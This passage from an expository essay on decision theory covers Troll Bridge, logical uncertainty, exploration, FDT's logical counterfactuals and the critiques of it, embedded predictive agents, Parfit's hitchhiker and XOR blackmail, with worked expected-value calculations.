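3. So it has proved two different payoffs for something it actually does, and PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to −10.
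5. So if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, crossing leads to −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10.

The agent stays off the bridge, and Demski objects to its reasoning. He thinks the agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would explode, as if its choice could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't object to the decision itself, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't know that its logic is consistent.

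A commenter on the post finds the reasoning sane, because to cross, the agent would have to prove that crossing is a good idea and therefore that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do. Demski replies with an analogy to chess, where a player has to work out what a move leads to before she can tell whether making it would be mad. If she assumes from the start that only a mad player would make the move, she may avoid it only because it looks mad, even though her avoiding it is the only reason it looks that way.

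The commenter's defence is plausible for an agent that needs proofs, but it doesn't cover a second version of the problem, in which the agent chooses by conditional expected utility and is certain of anything PA proves. To avoid conditioning on a probability-zero event, this agent crosses the bridge if its credence in crossing is zero, and stays off if its credence in staying off is zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10. Then the conditional expected utility of crossing is −10, so the agent would cross only because its credence in crossing was zero, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem applies as before, and the agent again stays off.

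This time the decision not to cross is a mistake. An agent with credence 0.01 that its logic is inconsistent should value crossing at roughly 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Instead, it is certain that there will be an explosion if it crosses, so it would refuse to cross even if an explosion had a utility of −0.000001.

Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". An inconsistency in the agent's logic would make it cross and also set off the troll, just as the lesion causes both smoking and cancer. The agent treats crossing as evidence of the inconsistency, so it doesn't cross. Knowing its own desires wouldn't help, because the inconsistency would be in its logic.

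The troll responds to the agent's reasons as well as its actions, which may seem unfair. But if PA is consistent, he will never have cause to punish this agent, and the agent loses the 10 only through its own reasoning. Another objection is that the proof depends on small details of the agent's code, such as what it does when two actions are tied. Demski replies that one can adjust the troll so that he also blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of a tie.

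### Uncertainty about one's own algorithm

An agent might be uncertain what its own algorithm will output, instead of following a special rule. Someone who hasn't worked out whether 7,919 is prime can reasonably have credence 0.5 that it is, although the answer is already settled. Similarly, an agent that hasn't finished deliberating can have credence 0.5 that it will take the $10. Researchers call this logical uncertainty.

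While the uncertainty lasts, the agent can condition on either action, and it doesn't have to act at random. As the cosmic ray problem showed, even a slight credence in the better action may be enough. (FDT instead intervenes on a variable that stands for the algorithm's output, and Wei Dai's version of UDT leaves the matter to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine.)

But an agent may have little uncertainty about an easy choice, since it can often predict what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein say that deliberately inducing uncertainty is only a partial remedy and seems unsatisfactory. An uncertain agent can also have unreasonable conditional credences. It could be unsure whether it will take the $10 and still be convinced, for a bad reason, that it would get nothing if it did.

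In Troll Bridge the bad reason is a valid proof. The argument requires only that the agent respect the proofs it has found and eventually find this one, not that it know every logical truth. An agent that let proofs influence its credences only loosely might cross the bridge. But respecting proofs more strictly would make its credences more accurate, so it would have to reason worse than it could in order to choose well.

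Agents that reason probabilistically avoid a related difficulty with Löb's theorem, which was long an obstacle to showing that an agent would keep its properties over time when it had to prove that its actions would meet some standard. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with this observation and sketch positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. Probabilities don't resolve Troll Bridge, because the proof still works when the agent uses them.

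### Exploring at random

An agent can also give every action a nonzero probability by occasionally choosing at random. Suppose that on 2% of occasions it tosses a coin to choose between the $1 and the $100. Each action then has a probability of at least 0.01, and if no cosmic rays are involved, the agent correctly values the actions at $1 and $100. But it takes the $1 one time in a hundred, which costs it an average of $0.99 per choice.

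Other experiments could do more harm. In an example of Demski's, doors of a certain shade of red might hide monsters that would destroy the universe, and the only way to find out is to open one. An agent that keeps exploring will eventually do so, but if the doors are all harmless, an agent that refuses to open them may never learn this.

Exploration also misleads the agent if a random act has different consequences from a deliberate one. The troll can count random exploration as a dumb reason and blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses for that reason. *Troll Bridge* describes an exploring agent that faces the bridge repeatedly and gets its credences from logical induction, which assigns credences to mathematical claims and improves them with further computation. This agent may cross for a long time, gaining 10 each time and apparently learning that crossing is safe, until it finds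 the proof and stops crossing.

An agent that learned only from experience and never looked for proofs could do better. The troll would still punish its random crossings, and those punishments might permanently deter it from choosing to cross. But if it started out confident enough that crossing was worthwhile, it would cross deliberately and keep getting 10.

### Letting the chance of a slip shrink to zero

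Taylor found a way for an agent to get the benefit of exploration in the five-and-ten problem without exploring. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 has no defined value for taking the $10, but if it gives any credence to taking the $10, it correctly values that action at $10. Taylor therefore considers a series of agents that are less and less likely to slip. Taking the $10 is worth $10 to each of them, so it is natural to give it the same value in the limit, where slips have probability zero. The resulting agent always takes the $10.

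Most of Taylor's post is a proof that an agent can have beliefs of this kind about itself without contradiction. She compares the idea to trembling-hand equilibrium in game theory, which requires strategies to make sense as the limit of strategies with occasional mistakes. Some philosophers, following Karl Popper, reach a similar position by treating conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio, so that P(o | a) can have a value even if P(a) is zero.

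Taking a limit doesn't solve the cosmic ray problem. Both actions already have some probability in that problem, so their values are defined without a limit. As the credence that the agent will decide on the $100 shrinks to zero, the value of taking the $100 approaches −$900.

Choices made in stages also cause problems. Suppose an agent can take one bill now or leave the choice between two others to its later self. If it expects its later self to choose badly, it may never leave the choice to it, and the later self then has no incentive to choose well. Taylor first wrote that her method avoids this problem, then added a note that it sometimes doesn't. She also left open whether the method would fail on some version of Troll Bridge.

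### Learning what actions lead to

Agents that face similar choices repeatedly can learn from the results. Demski (2018) proposed in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* that an agent shouldn't have expectations about its actions that it could systematically correct.

His example is a game of matching pennies in which the opponent sees the agent's move before replying. The agent gets 0 whatever it plays, but each time the other move would have paid 1 if the opponent's reply had stayed the same. An agent that follows CDT comes to expect 0.5 from each move, although it has never received anything. An agent that follows EDT expects 0. If both can decline to play and receive 0.25, the follower of EDT declines and the follower of CDT keeps playing. (Demski's text has EDT chasing the illusory 0.5, but his argument requires CDT.)

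If agents meet this standard, their causal and conditional expectations should converge for any action they keep taking. Demski took this, together with his Dutch book against CDT, as support for a view he called "CDT=EDT". But he noted a major caveat, which is that experience can't correct an agent's expectations about an action it never takes, and nobody can win money from the agent with bets that apply only if it takes that action. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* adds that conditional expectations can be nonsensical even for actions that are merely very unlikely. Learning is therefore least reliable for actions the agent rarely or never takes, which are the ones that raised the problem.

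*Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* makes an earlier argument for the same view. In it, the agent chooses a probability for each action and knows which probabilities it will choose. Every action can then have some chance of happening. But the agent can't condition on choosing different probabilities, because it is certain that it won't. The original problem therefore returns for strategies instead of actions.

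Demski gave up the view in *CDT=EDT=UDT*, partly because all his arguments for it seemed to assume that every action has a nonzero probability. Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor persuaded him. The predictor fills the large box only if a simulation of the agent, seeing that box full, takes it and leaves the small one. An agent that sees a full box can therefore be certain that it will one-box. Exploration can't give two-boxing any probability here, because the predictor would have foreseen a random choice to two-box and left the large box empty. If the agent's rule for exploring is to do the opposite of whatever it is nearly certain it will do, then being certain that it will one-box would force it to two-box.

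Learning doesn't help either. The agent sees a full box only when it one-boxes, so it never finds out what would happen if it saw a full box and took both, and it can believe anything about that case. Demski shows that a designer could make such an agent one-box or two-box by changing its initial beliefs about two-boxing.

Demski proposed that the agent should take seriously the possibility that it is in the predictor's simulation. A full box would then no longer prove that it will one-box, because the simulated agent sees a full box whatever it goes on to do. He also thought the agent could get the missing data in other ways, such as running its own algorithm to see what it would do on seeing a full box, and observing that whenever the answer is "take both", the real box is empty. He hadn't worked out how to combine these observations into a learning method. He has since added a note at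 the top of the post withdrawing his support for the direction it advocates, though he stands by most of the specific observations and would welcome a version that works.

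## How does functional decision theory choose an action?

An agent that follows EDT can't evaluate an action that it is certain it won't take. CDT avoids this by intervening on the action, but it then treats the action as independent of anything that predicts or copies the agent. FDT instead intervenes on the output of the agent's decision function, the fixed set of rules that takes the agent's beliefs and goals and returns an action. The agent considers what would happen if this function returned each possible action, and picks the one with the best results.

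### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Someone who sees one display 7,336 can be fairly sure that the other will too, although neither affects the other. She could be wrong if she misread the display or a cosmic ray struck a circuit. But if both calculators work properly, they must display the same result, because they are computing the same function.

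Something subjunctively depends on a function if it would be different had the function's output been different. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo compute the same sum, both displays subjunctively depend on that sum. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe writes down whatever the Paris calculator displays, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, since she would have written something else if the display had been different. Correlation alone is not enough. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours do not subjunctively depend on each other, because buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

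Two calculators can agree even when no event in their common past explains it. People on Earth learned arithmetic from one another, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans and aliens at opposite ends of the universe could discover it independently, and their calculators would still agree.

The twins in the prisoner's dilemma are like the two calculators. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast and the agent's choice depend on the same function because the predictor has an accurate model of how the agent decides. She doesn't have to make her own decisions the same way.

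### The three rules

Let V be the utility of the outcome and E its expected value. Each theory tells the agent to choose the a that maximises a different quantity:

EDT: E(V | act = a)

CDT: E(V | do(act = a))

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = a))

P stands for the agent's credences and G for a graph. In CDT, the graph has an arrow from each cause to its effects. FDT's graph also has nodes for the outputs of mathematical functions, with arrows to whatever subjunctively depends on them. One such node, FDT(P, G), stands for the output of the agent's own decision procedure when run on those credences and that graph. The agent intervenes on this node as CDT intervenes on the act.

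The agent needs only a name for the procedure's output, which it can use without knowing what the output is. Its credences can therefore be about a procedure that takes those same credences as input, although this looks circular. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

The three formulas give the same answer if everything correlated with the act is an effect of it, as when the student decided whether to study. (When the agent has observed something relevant, FDT also differs from the other theories in how it uses the observation.)

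### Newcomb's problem

The graph for an agent who follows FDT is the same as before, except that the decision function replaces the predisposition at the top, with arrows to the act and to the prediction. To evaluate one-boxing, the agent sets the function's output to "one box". The act then matches the output, and the prediction matches it with probability 0.99, so her credence that the box is full is 0.99. If she sets the output to "two boxes", that credence is 0.01. One-boxing is therefore worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as under EDT, and she takes one box. FDT and EDT give the same figures here because no arrow runs into the function's node, so intervening on it has the same effect as conditioning on it. However, an intervention doesn't require any prior credence in the output, so she values one-boxing at $990,000 even if she is certain that she will take both boxes.

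An agent who knows that she follows FDT can work out that she will one-box and that box B is almost certainly full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she should still leave the extra thousand, because to evaluate taking both boxes, she has to suppose that her function returns "two boxes", which the predictor would probably have foreseen. Under that supposition, box B is probably empty, even though she believes that it is actually full. She won't suppose that her choice changes while an accurate forecast of it stays the same, but she doesn't think that her choice sends a signal into the past.

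Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the argument that two-boxing is better whether the box is full or empty. That argument varies the act while holding the prediction fixed, which they think begs the question in favour of CDT. They compare it to imagining that a working calculator displays 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the sum is still 7,336. If the prediction varies with the act, one-boxing is better.

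The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, denies that causal decision theorists imagine anything impossible. When a two-boxer asks what would happen if she took one box, he argues, she is considering a situation in which her decision function returns "one box". This is a good reply when the predictor is fallible, because it is then unlikely but possible that the agent will one-box and find the box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares then have to argue that choosing on the basis of such an unlikely combination is a mistake, and one-boxers and two-boxers already disagreed about that.

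### The smoking lesion

An agent who follows FDT needs a different graph for the smoking lesion, because the lesion isn't a prediction of anyone's decision. Whether she develops cancer doesn't depend on what her decision function returns.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's model, smoking is worth $1,000 to an agent with the lesion and −$1 to an agent without it. These two utility functions give two versions of the decision function, and the lesion determines which version controls the act. The agent can't tell which one she is running. Let p be her credence that she has the lesion, and q her credence that the version for people without the lesion returns "smoke".

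Suppose that she does in fact have the lesion. People with it have a 1% chance of avoiding cancer, which she values at $10,000, and people without it have a 99% chance, which she values at $990,000. She compares

Output "smoke": p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Output "refrain": p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The terms multiplied by 1 − p are identical, because if she doesn't have the lesion, the other version of the function controls what she does. Smoking is therefore worth p × $1,000 more than refraining, so she smokes whenever p is greater than zero.

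An agent without the lesion loses a dollar by smoking. By the same reasoning, "smoke" is worth (1 − p) × $1 less to her than "refrain", so she refrains. In a population of FDT agents, everyone with the lesion therefore smokes and nobody else does. An EDT agent who learned of such a correlation, and had no other evidence about whether she had the lesion, would refrain. An FDT agent can know about it and still smoke, because p is the same whichever output she supposes.

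*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses a simpler model in which the decision function is the sole cause of the act. With the payoffs above, smoking would be worth the full $1,000 more than not smoking. But if the lesion doesn't affect what the function takes as input, this model can't explain why people with the lesion smoke more than others.

The table compares the three rules for an agent who starts with credence 0.5 that box B is full or, in the smoking problem, that she has the lesion. As before, it assumes that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does.

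| Rule | One box | Both boxes | Refrain | Smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | $500,000 | $500,500 |

An agent who follows FDT can therefore take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem, contrary to Gibbard and Harper's claim. She applies the same formula to both problems, but their graphs differ. An arrow runs from her decision function to the prediction in Newcomb's problem, while no arrow runs from it to the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. If she left out the arrow to the prediction, applying the same formula would lead her to take both boxes.

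### Where does the graph come from?

FDT requires a graph of logical dependence but has no general method for constructing one. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred an operation that revises an agent's credences to fit the supposition that a given mathematical statement is true, but they don't know how to define it. They therefore take the graph as an input, much as CDT takes a causal graph. Pearl has explained how to work out causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical dependence. An experimenter can flip a switch to see whether a lamp responds, but she can't make 6,288 + 1,048 equal something else to see which calculators respond. Yudkowsky and Soares call working out logical dependence perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and they aren't sure that Pearl's methods can solve it.

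Choosing an action with FDT is difficult because the theory relies on logical counterfactuals, which are suppositions that a mathematical fact is false. If a function returns "one box" for a certain input, it couldn't have returned anything else for that input. Yudkowsky and Soares consider avoiding this difficulty by having the agent ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, which is at least possible. But the predictor has modelled the function she actually uses. For the prediction to match her choice, she would have to suppose that everyone who models her actual function gets the other function's output, which is also impossible.

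Schwarz asks why the agent can't just suppose that she is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice. That supposition would be enough for Newcomb's problem, since the predictor has examined what kind of agent she is. It is less clear that it would be enough for the twins, because she could be a different kind of agent while her twin stayed the same.

Schwarz has several worries about supposing something mathematically false. Mathematicians do this in proofs by contradiction, but they then accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT worked like that, an agent who supposed that it recommended two-boxing could conclude that box B would be empty, that it would be full, and that it would contain a round square.

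Another worry is that the agent presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something it rules out, so her credences break the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's representation theorem covers FDT as well as CDT, but the theorem requires credences under a supposition to obey those laws.

Schwarz also asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT returns a different answer in one problem should hold its answers in other problems fixed. If those answers can change too, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of acting differently in some other situation.

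The philosopher William MacAskill raises a similar objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He points out that the laws of nature rely on mathematics, so in the closest world where 6,288 + 1,048 isn't 7,336, there might not be any atoms. An agent who compared worlds like that would learn nothing about which box to take.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people already manage this sort of reasoning. Mathematicians can discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably impossible. An agent who follows FDT only has to answer narrower questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her function's output changed. The comparison with mathematicians is reassuring while the agent doesn't know her own output, but less so once she has worked it out, because mathematicians don't usually ask what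 would follow if a theorem they had proved were false.

Demski, in comments on MacAskill's essay, thinks that logical induction answers the worry about the laws of probability, because it provides reasonable credences for an agent who isn't certain of everything her beliefs entail. He admits that it hasn't yet produced the logical counterfactuals that FDT needs. He would consider this reason enough to reject FDT if another approach could avoid the difficulty, but he doubts that any can. EDT, for example, has to deal with agents who can prove what they will do, as in the five-and-ten problem. Demski also argued that CDT needs logical counterfactuals because physics is mathematics. He withdrew that argument after another commenter pointed out that one can define causal counterfactuals by imagining a sudden change in the state of a physical system. Such a change breaks the laws of physics but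 doesn't contradict arithmetic, so counterfactuals are less of a problem for CDT than for FDT.

Demski also suggests that agents might be able to learn the graph. Suppose a robot repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Every time it cooperates, so does the copy. The robot would probably find it easier to conclude that it controls the copy than to discover that the two are running on separate computers. An agent using ordinary methods for finding causes might therefore draw some of FDT's arrows by mistake. Demski doesn't regard this as a proper foundation, because the arrows would be right only by accident.

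### Which function is a calculator computing?

Even with a theory of logical counterfactuals, an agent would have to know which physical systems compute her decision function. MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. If the minus sign means the same there, the foreign calculator finds the sum and then reverses its sign. If it marks positive numbers there, the calculator computes the same function as ours. MacAskill argues that the two calculators are just physical processes, and that which functions they compute depends on how we choose to read them. The same would apply to an agent and a predictor's simulation of her, so FDT would recommend one-boxing on one reading of the simulation and two-boxing on another.

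One commenter answers that the agent doesn't need a single correct reading. Suppose she speaks English and her simulation speaks French. If her function returned "one box", the simulation would produce "une boîte", and the predictor would fill the box. The agent can use whichever translation fits how the predictor responds to the simulation. Differences in speed or power consumption matter only if they affect the payoff. The foreign calculator is no harder, since its display would change whenever ours did, however anyone read the minus sign.

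But MacAskill has a stronger version of the objection. On most accounts, a physical process computes a function if one can map its states onto the steps of the computation, and with enough ingenuity one can find such a mapping for very many processes. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function. She would then have to suppose a different economy whenever she supposed a different output, and that change might matter more to her than what is in the boxes.

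Demski agrees that a satisfactory account mustn't have this result, and calls it one of the main obstacles to finding one. He adds that other subjects need such an account too. For example, if a creature's suffering depends on what its brain computes, there must be a fact about what brains compute. This gives people who already hold that view of the mind a reason to expect that a satisfactory account exists. MacAskill could accept the connection and conclude that the view of the mind has the same problem.

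### Predictors who don't simulate

Yudkowsky and Soares's predictor has an accurate model of the agent, but she could make good predictions without one. MacAskill suggests that Scots might tend to one-box and English people to two-box, so a predictor could go by nationality, or by the agent's past behavior. In either case she isn't computing the agent's decision function, so FDT seems to treat the correlation as merely statistical and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most realistic predictors would be like this. If so, FDT would usually recommend two-boxing, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason to accept FDT.

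Several commenters reply that two-boxing is correct when the predictor bases its prediction on nationality. An English agent who knows how the predictor works also knows that box B is empty, and leaving the thousand behind won't make her Scottish. EDT also recommends taking both boxes, since she learns nothing new about her nationality from her choice.

The case is harder when agents can't see the evidence the predictor used. Suppose the predictor relies on old school reports that the agents have never read, and is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. One-boxers then average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. EDT recommends taking one box. FDT recommends taking both, because what a teacher wrote years ago doesn't depend on what the agent's function returns now. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly on the basis of how much its followers earn, but EDT's followers earn more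 here.

Defenders of functional decision theory can still appeal to the test of whether a follower of causal decision theory would want to bind herself in advance. She would if a predictor was going to examine her, but not if it was only going to read an old report. This gives them a reason to treat the two predictors differently, though it is close to the reason two-boxers give for taking both boxes in every version.

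Demski accepts that FDT should two-box in some of these cases. He suggests distinguishing Newcomb problems in which the prediction is only correlated with the choice from those in which it depends on the agent's function. He also concedes that FDT seems to recommend two-boxing more often than one would like. MacAskill replies that FDT then loses much of its motivation, because the intuition for one-boxing never depended on how the predictor made her forecast.

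MacAskill adds that the distinction will make FDT's recommendations jump arbitrarily. If a physical process affects both how people choose and whether box B is full, as the lesion affects both smoking and cancer, FDT recommends two-boxing. If that process were changed little by little into a full-blown predictor, FDT would at some point switch to one-boxing, and it seems implausible that a tiny physical change could make such a difference.

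Commenters point out that any theory's recommendation will switch at some point as the facts vary smoothly. As one hotel gets gradually more expensive, a traveller will eventually switch to another, but when she switches, she barely cares which hotel she gets. MacAskill's example is different if a process must either compute the agent's function or not, because the value of one-boxing could then suddenly rise by almost a million dollars.

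The jump disappears if the agent is uncertain about the dependence. Let c be her credence that the predictor is modelling her decision function with 99% accuracy, and suppose that otherwise the contents of the box don't depend on her output. Changing her output from "two boxes" to "one box" raises the chance that the box is full by 0.98 × c, which is worth c × $980,000, and costs her $1,000. She should take one box if c is greater than about 0.001. Near that figure, the two choices are worth almost the same, as in the hotel example. So an FDT agent would one-box even if she thought it very unlikely that the predictor was modelling her. The objection about crude predictors therefore matters much less in practice, except where the agent is nearly certain that the predictor is using something like a school report.

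### Conditioning on the function's output

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an evidential version of FDT that some of its supporters hope for. The agent would condition on the output of her decision function instead of intervening on it, and so maximise

E(V | FDT(P) = a)

This version doesn't need a graph, because the agent's credences would already reflect what is correlated with each output. In Newcomb's problem it recommends one-boxing, since the prediction is correlated with the output. It recommends smoking in Yudkowsky and Soares's model of the lesion, because the lesion determines which version of the function controls the act and isn't correlated with what either version returns. It would also help with the cosmic ray problem. A ray changes the act but not what the function returns, so the output "$100" is worth about $100, provided the agent has some credence that the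 function returns it.

That proviso is hard to meet, because an agent who knows that the function returns "one box" has credence zero in "two boxes" and can't condition on it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has defined conditional probabilities that work for false logical statements, so they use the graph. Demski says that logical induction does let an agent condition on an output while she is still uncertain about it. But he thinks the resulting theory is closer to EDT and matches FDT only in some problems. It would also be vulnerable to Troll Bridge, where the misleading proof is about what the agent's own program returns.

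### Cooperation by conditioning alone

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, show how an agent can cooperate, as FDT recommends, without using a graph of logical dependence or any intervention. They call the agent's reasoning evidential. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including what the agent itself will do. The agent updates on its own actions as well as its perceptions, so acting in a certain way rules out every universe in which it would have acted differently.

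Take the prisoner's dilemma between twins, with the earlier payoffs, and suppose the agent isn't sure that the other player is a copy.

| Universe | Credence |
|---|---|
| Copies, and both cooperate | 0.45 |
| Copies, and both defect | 0.45 |
| Not copies (four combinations of choices) | 0.025 each |

The agent assigns half its credence to universes where it cooperates, and the other player also cooperates in 95% of that half. Cooperating is therefore worth 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000. If the agent defects, the other player cooperates with probability 0.05, so defecting is worth 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000, and the agent cooperates. The usual kind of agent doesn't treat its own action as evidence about the other player. It would have credence 0.5 that the other player cooperates, whether or not the agent does, so it would defect to gain the extra $1,000.

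Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent can expect others to resemble it without any special assumption. Their idealised agent starts with a Solomonoff prior, which gives more credence to universes that a shorter program can describe. Describing one decision procedure that two players share takes a shorter program than describing two unrelated procedures, so the agent begins with some credence that others will choose as it does. They also prove that when such agents play one another, they come close to an equilibrium in which each responds best to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the others are to it.

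The proof requires each agent's prior to give some credence to the universe the agent is actually in, a condition called a "grain of truth". This is hard to satisfy because that universe contains the agent and the other players. If one player widens its hypotheses to include the other's strategy, its own strategy may change, and the other must then widen its hypotheses too, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues construct a prior for which this process reaches a stable point and prove that such a prior exists.

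They also assume that the agent's credences leave it uncertain enough about its own behaviour for every policy to have a defined value. This sets aside the problem of conditioning on an action that the agent is sure it won't take. The theorem shows that the agent's predictions become accurate over time only for the history it lives through, so the agent may still be wrong about what would have followed from actions it never takes.

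The agent cooperates with its twin because it conditions on its own act, and it would treat the smoking lesion in the same way. It has no graph showing that a forecast depends on its decision and a lesion doesn't. If its hypotheses still linked smoking to the lesion after it had accounted for its own desires, it would choose not to smoke.

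## Why can learning a fact make an agent that conditions do worse?

An agent that follows EDT or CDT first conditions on whatever it has observed, then compares its actions. Learning more usually helps an agent to choose, but it can do harm when somebody has predicted how the agent would respond to an observation and used the prediction to decide whether the agent gets to make that observation. In the simplest such cases, EDT and CDT recommend the same choice, and the agent does worse for it.

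### Parfit's hitchhiker

The hitchhiker problem goes back to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He offers the only other driver a great reward for taking him home, but he can't pay until he gets there. A blush or his tone of voice gives him away whenever he lies, and he never does anything that would be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he can't convincingly promise to pay.

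In the version with a $1,000 payment and a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy, the lift is worth $1,000,000 to the agent. Once she has reached the city, her credence that she has survived is 1, whether or not she pays. The outcome is worth $999,000 to her if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so EDT recommends refusing. CDT uses the same two figures, because her payment is no longer correlated with anything except its own effects.

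In the desert the comparison looks different. The driver believes an honest promise 99% of the time and a false one 1% of the time, so the two ways of responding to a safe arrival are worth

Pay on arrival: 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010

Refuse on arrival: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

*Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out that the driver doesn't need to be an extraordinary judge of character, because even a modest rise in the chance of survival is worth more than $1,000.

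While the agent is still in the desert, both EDT and CDT favour paying. EDT does so because being someone who will pay is evidence that the driver will stop, and CDT because binding herself to pay would cause the driver to stop. Both theories oppose paying once she is in the city, though the only change is that she now knows she is safe.

### Two full boxes

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes works the same way. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the other box after seeing that both are full. An agent who sees both boxes full gets $1,000,000 by taking only box B and $1,001,000 by taking both, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes.

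Because the agent can see that box B is full, her choice is no longer evidence about what it contains, so EDT's usual reason for one-boxing no longer applies. A predictor who is right 99% of the time will show a full box to an agent who takes both boxes about once in a hundred tries. When that happens, she leaves with $1,001,000, more than any one-boxer gets, so a two-boxer can still say that she always takes the most money the boxes in front of her offer.

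Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the hitchhiker problem again, since in both the agent receives something worth a million only if someone expects her to give up a thousand afterwards. Some philosophers would nevertheless pay the driver but take both boxes. They suspect that this is because of how the problems are described. The box problem draws attention to the money left behind, while the hitchhiker problem makes us think of dying in the desert, and refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life.

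That last difference may matter more than they acknowledge. If the agent cares about keeping her word, her utilities should reflect it, and EDT and CDT may then tell her to pay. The hitchhiker problem counts against those theories only for someone who would pay even if she didn't care about keeping her word. To be consistent, that person should also leave the thousand in the transparent box, as FDT recommends.

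### XOR blackmail

EDT and CDT disagree again in a case that Soares and Fallenstein devised and that Yudkowsky and Soares retell with termites. An agent has heard a rumour that her house is infested, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known for her honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the agent would send her $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. She sends the letter only if either the house has termites or the agent will pay, but not both. The letter explains all this. The case is called XOR blackmail, where XOR is the logical term for "one or the other, but not both". In *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name "blackmail", and the predictor indeed makes no threat and didn't put the termites there.

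Suppose the predictor is never wrong and the agent's prior for termites, her credence before any letter arrives, is 1%.

| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Now the letter arrives. Given that the agent pays, the house has no termites and she loses $1,000. Given that she refuses, it has termites and she loses $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying. Before the letter, the same agent would have valued the two policies at

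Pay: 0.01 × −$1,000,000 + 0.99 × −$1,000 = −$10,990

Refuse: 0.01 × −$1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = −$10,000

(*Cheating Death in Damascus* charges the payer $1,000 even when no letter comes. That would make the first figure −$11,000, but refusing would still be better.)

An agent who conditioned on whole policies, using her prior, would therefore refuse to pay. She wouldn't need a causal graph, because her credence in termites is 0.01 given either policy. A policy of paying only makes the letter come when the house is sound instead of when it is infested, and it costs her $1,000 each time.

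An agent who follows CDT also refuses to pay, even after reading the letter. She uses the same probability of termites for both actions, and paying leaves her $1,000 poorer. An evidential decision theorist could therefore avoid this loss either by reasoning causally or by not updating on the letter, but only not updating would also get her out of the desert in Parfit's hitchhiker problem.

In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, the victim is an artificial agent that trades shares. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the agent perfectly asks it for $100 million. Once the message arrives, an agent that follows EDT compares losing $100 million with losing $150 million, and pays. Under the probabilities it held before the message, a policy of paying costs $100.2 million on average, and a policy of refusing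 costs $0.6 million.

EDT still recommends paying even if the predictor is imperfect. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about the termite victim, then once the agent has the letter, her credence in termites is about 0.0001 given that she pays and 0.5 given that she refuses. She therefore expects to lose about $1,100 by paying and $500,000 by refusing.

Defences that helped EDT with the smoking lesion don't help here. The tickle defence relies on the agent's knowledge of her own desires, but even if she knows them perfectly, the letter still makes her choice evidence about whether she has termites. Ratification fails too, because a perfect predictor would have foreseen a last-minute change of mind, so paying still looks best to an agent who has decided to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that only an agent who was already certain she would refuse could avoid paying, because she couldn't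 condition on paying. They don't think this counts in EDT's favour, since somebody else would have had to work out the right choice and persuade her that she would make it.

An evidential decision theorist can also reply that if the predictor forecasts by simulating the agent reading the letter, the agent can't tell whether she is real or simulated. A simulated agent sees the letter whether or not there are termites, so she learns less from seeing it. EDT may then recommend refusing to pay, depending on how likely she thinks it is that she is simulated. But this reply doesn't work if the predictor uses some other method.

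### What updating leaves out

Let π be a policy and x something the agent might observe, including the absence of a letter. The value of the policy by the prior is

V(π) = Σ P(x | π) × V(π | x)

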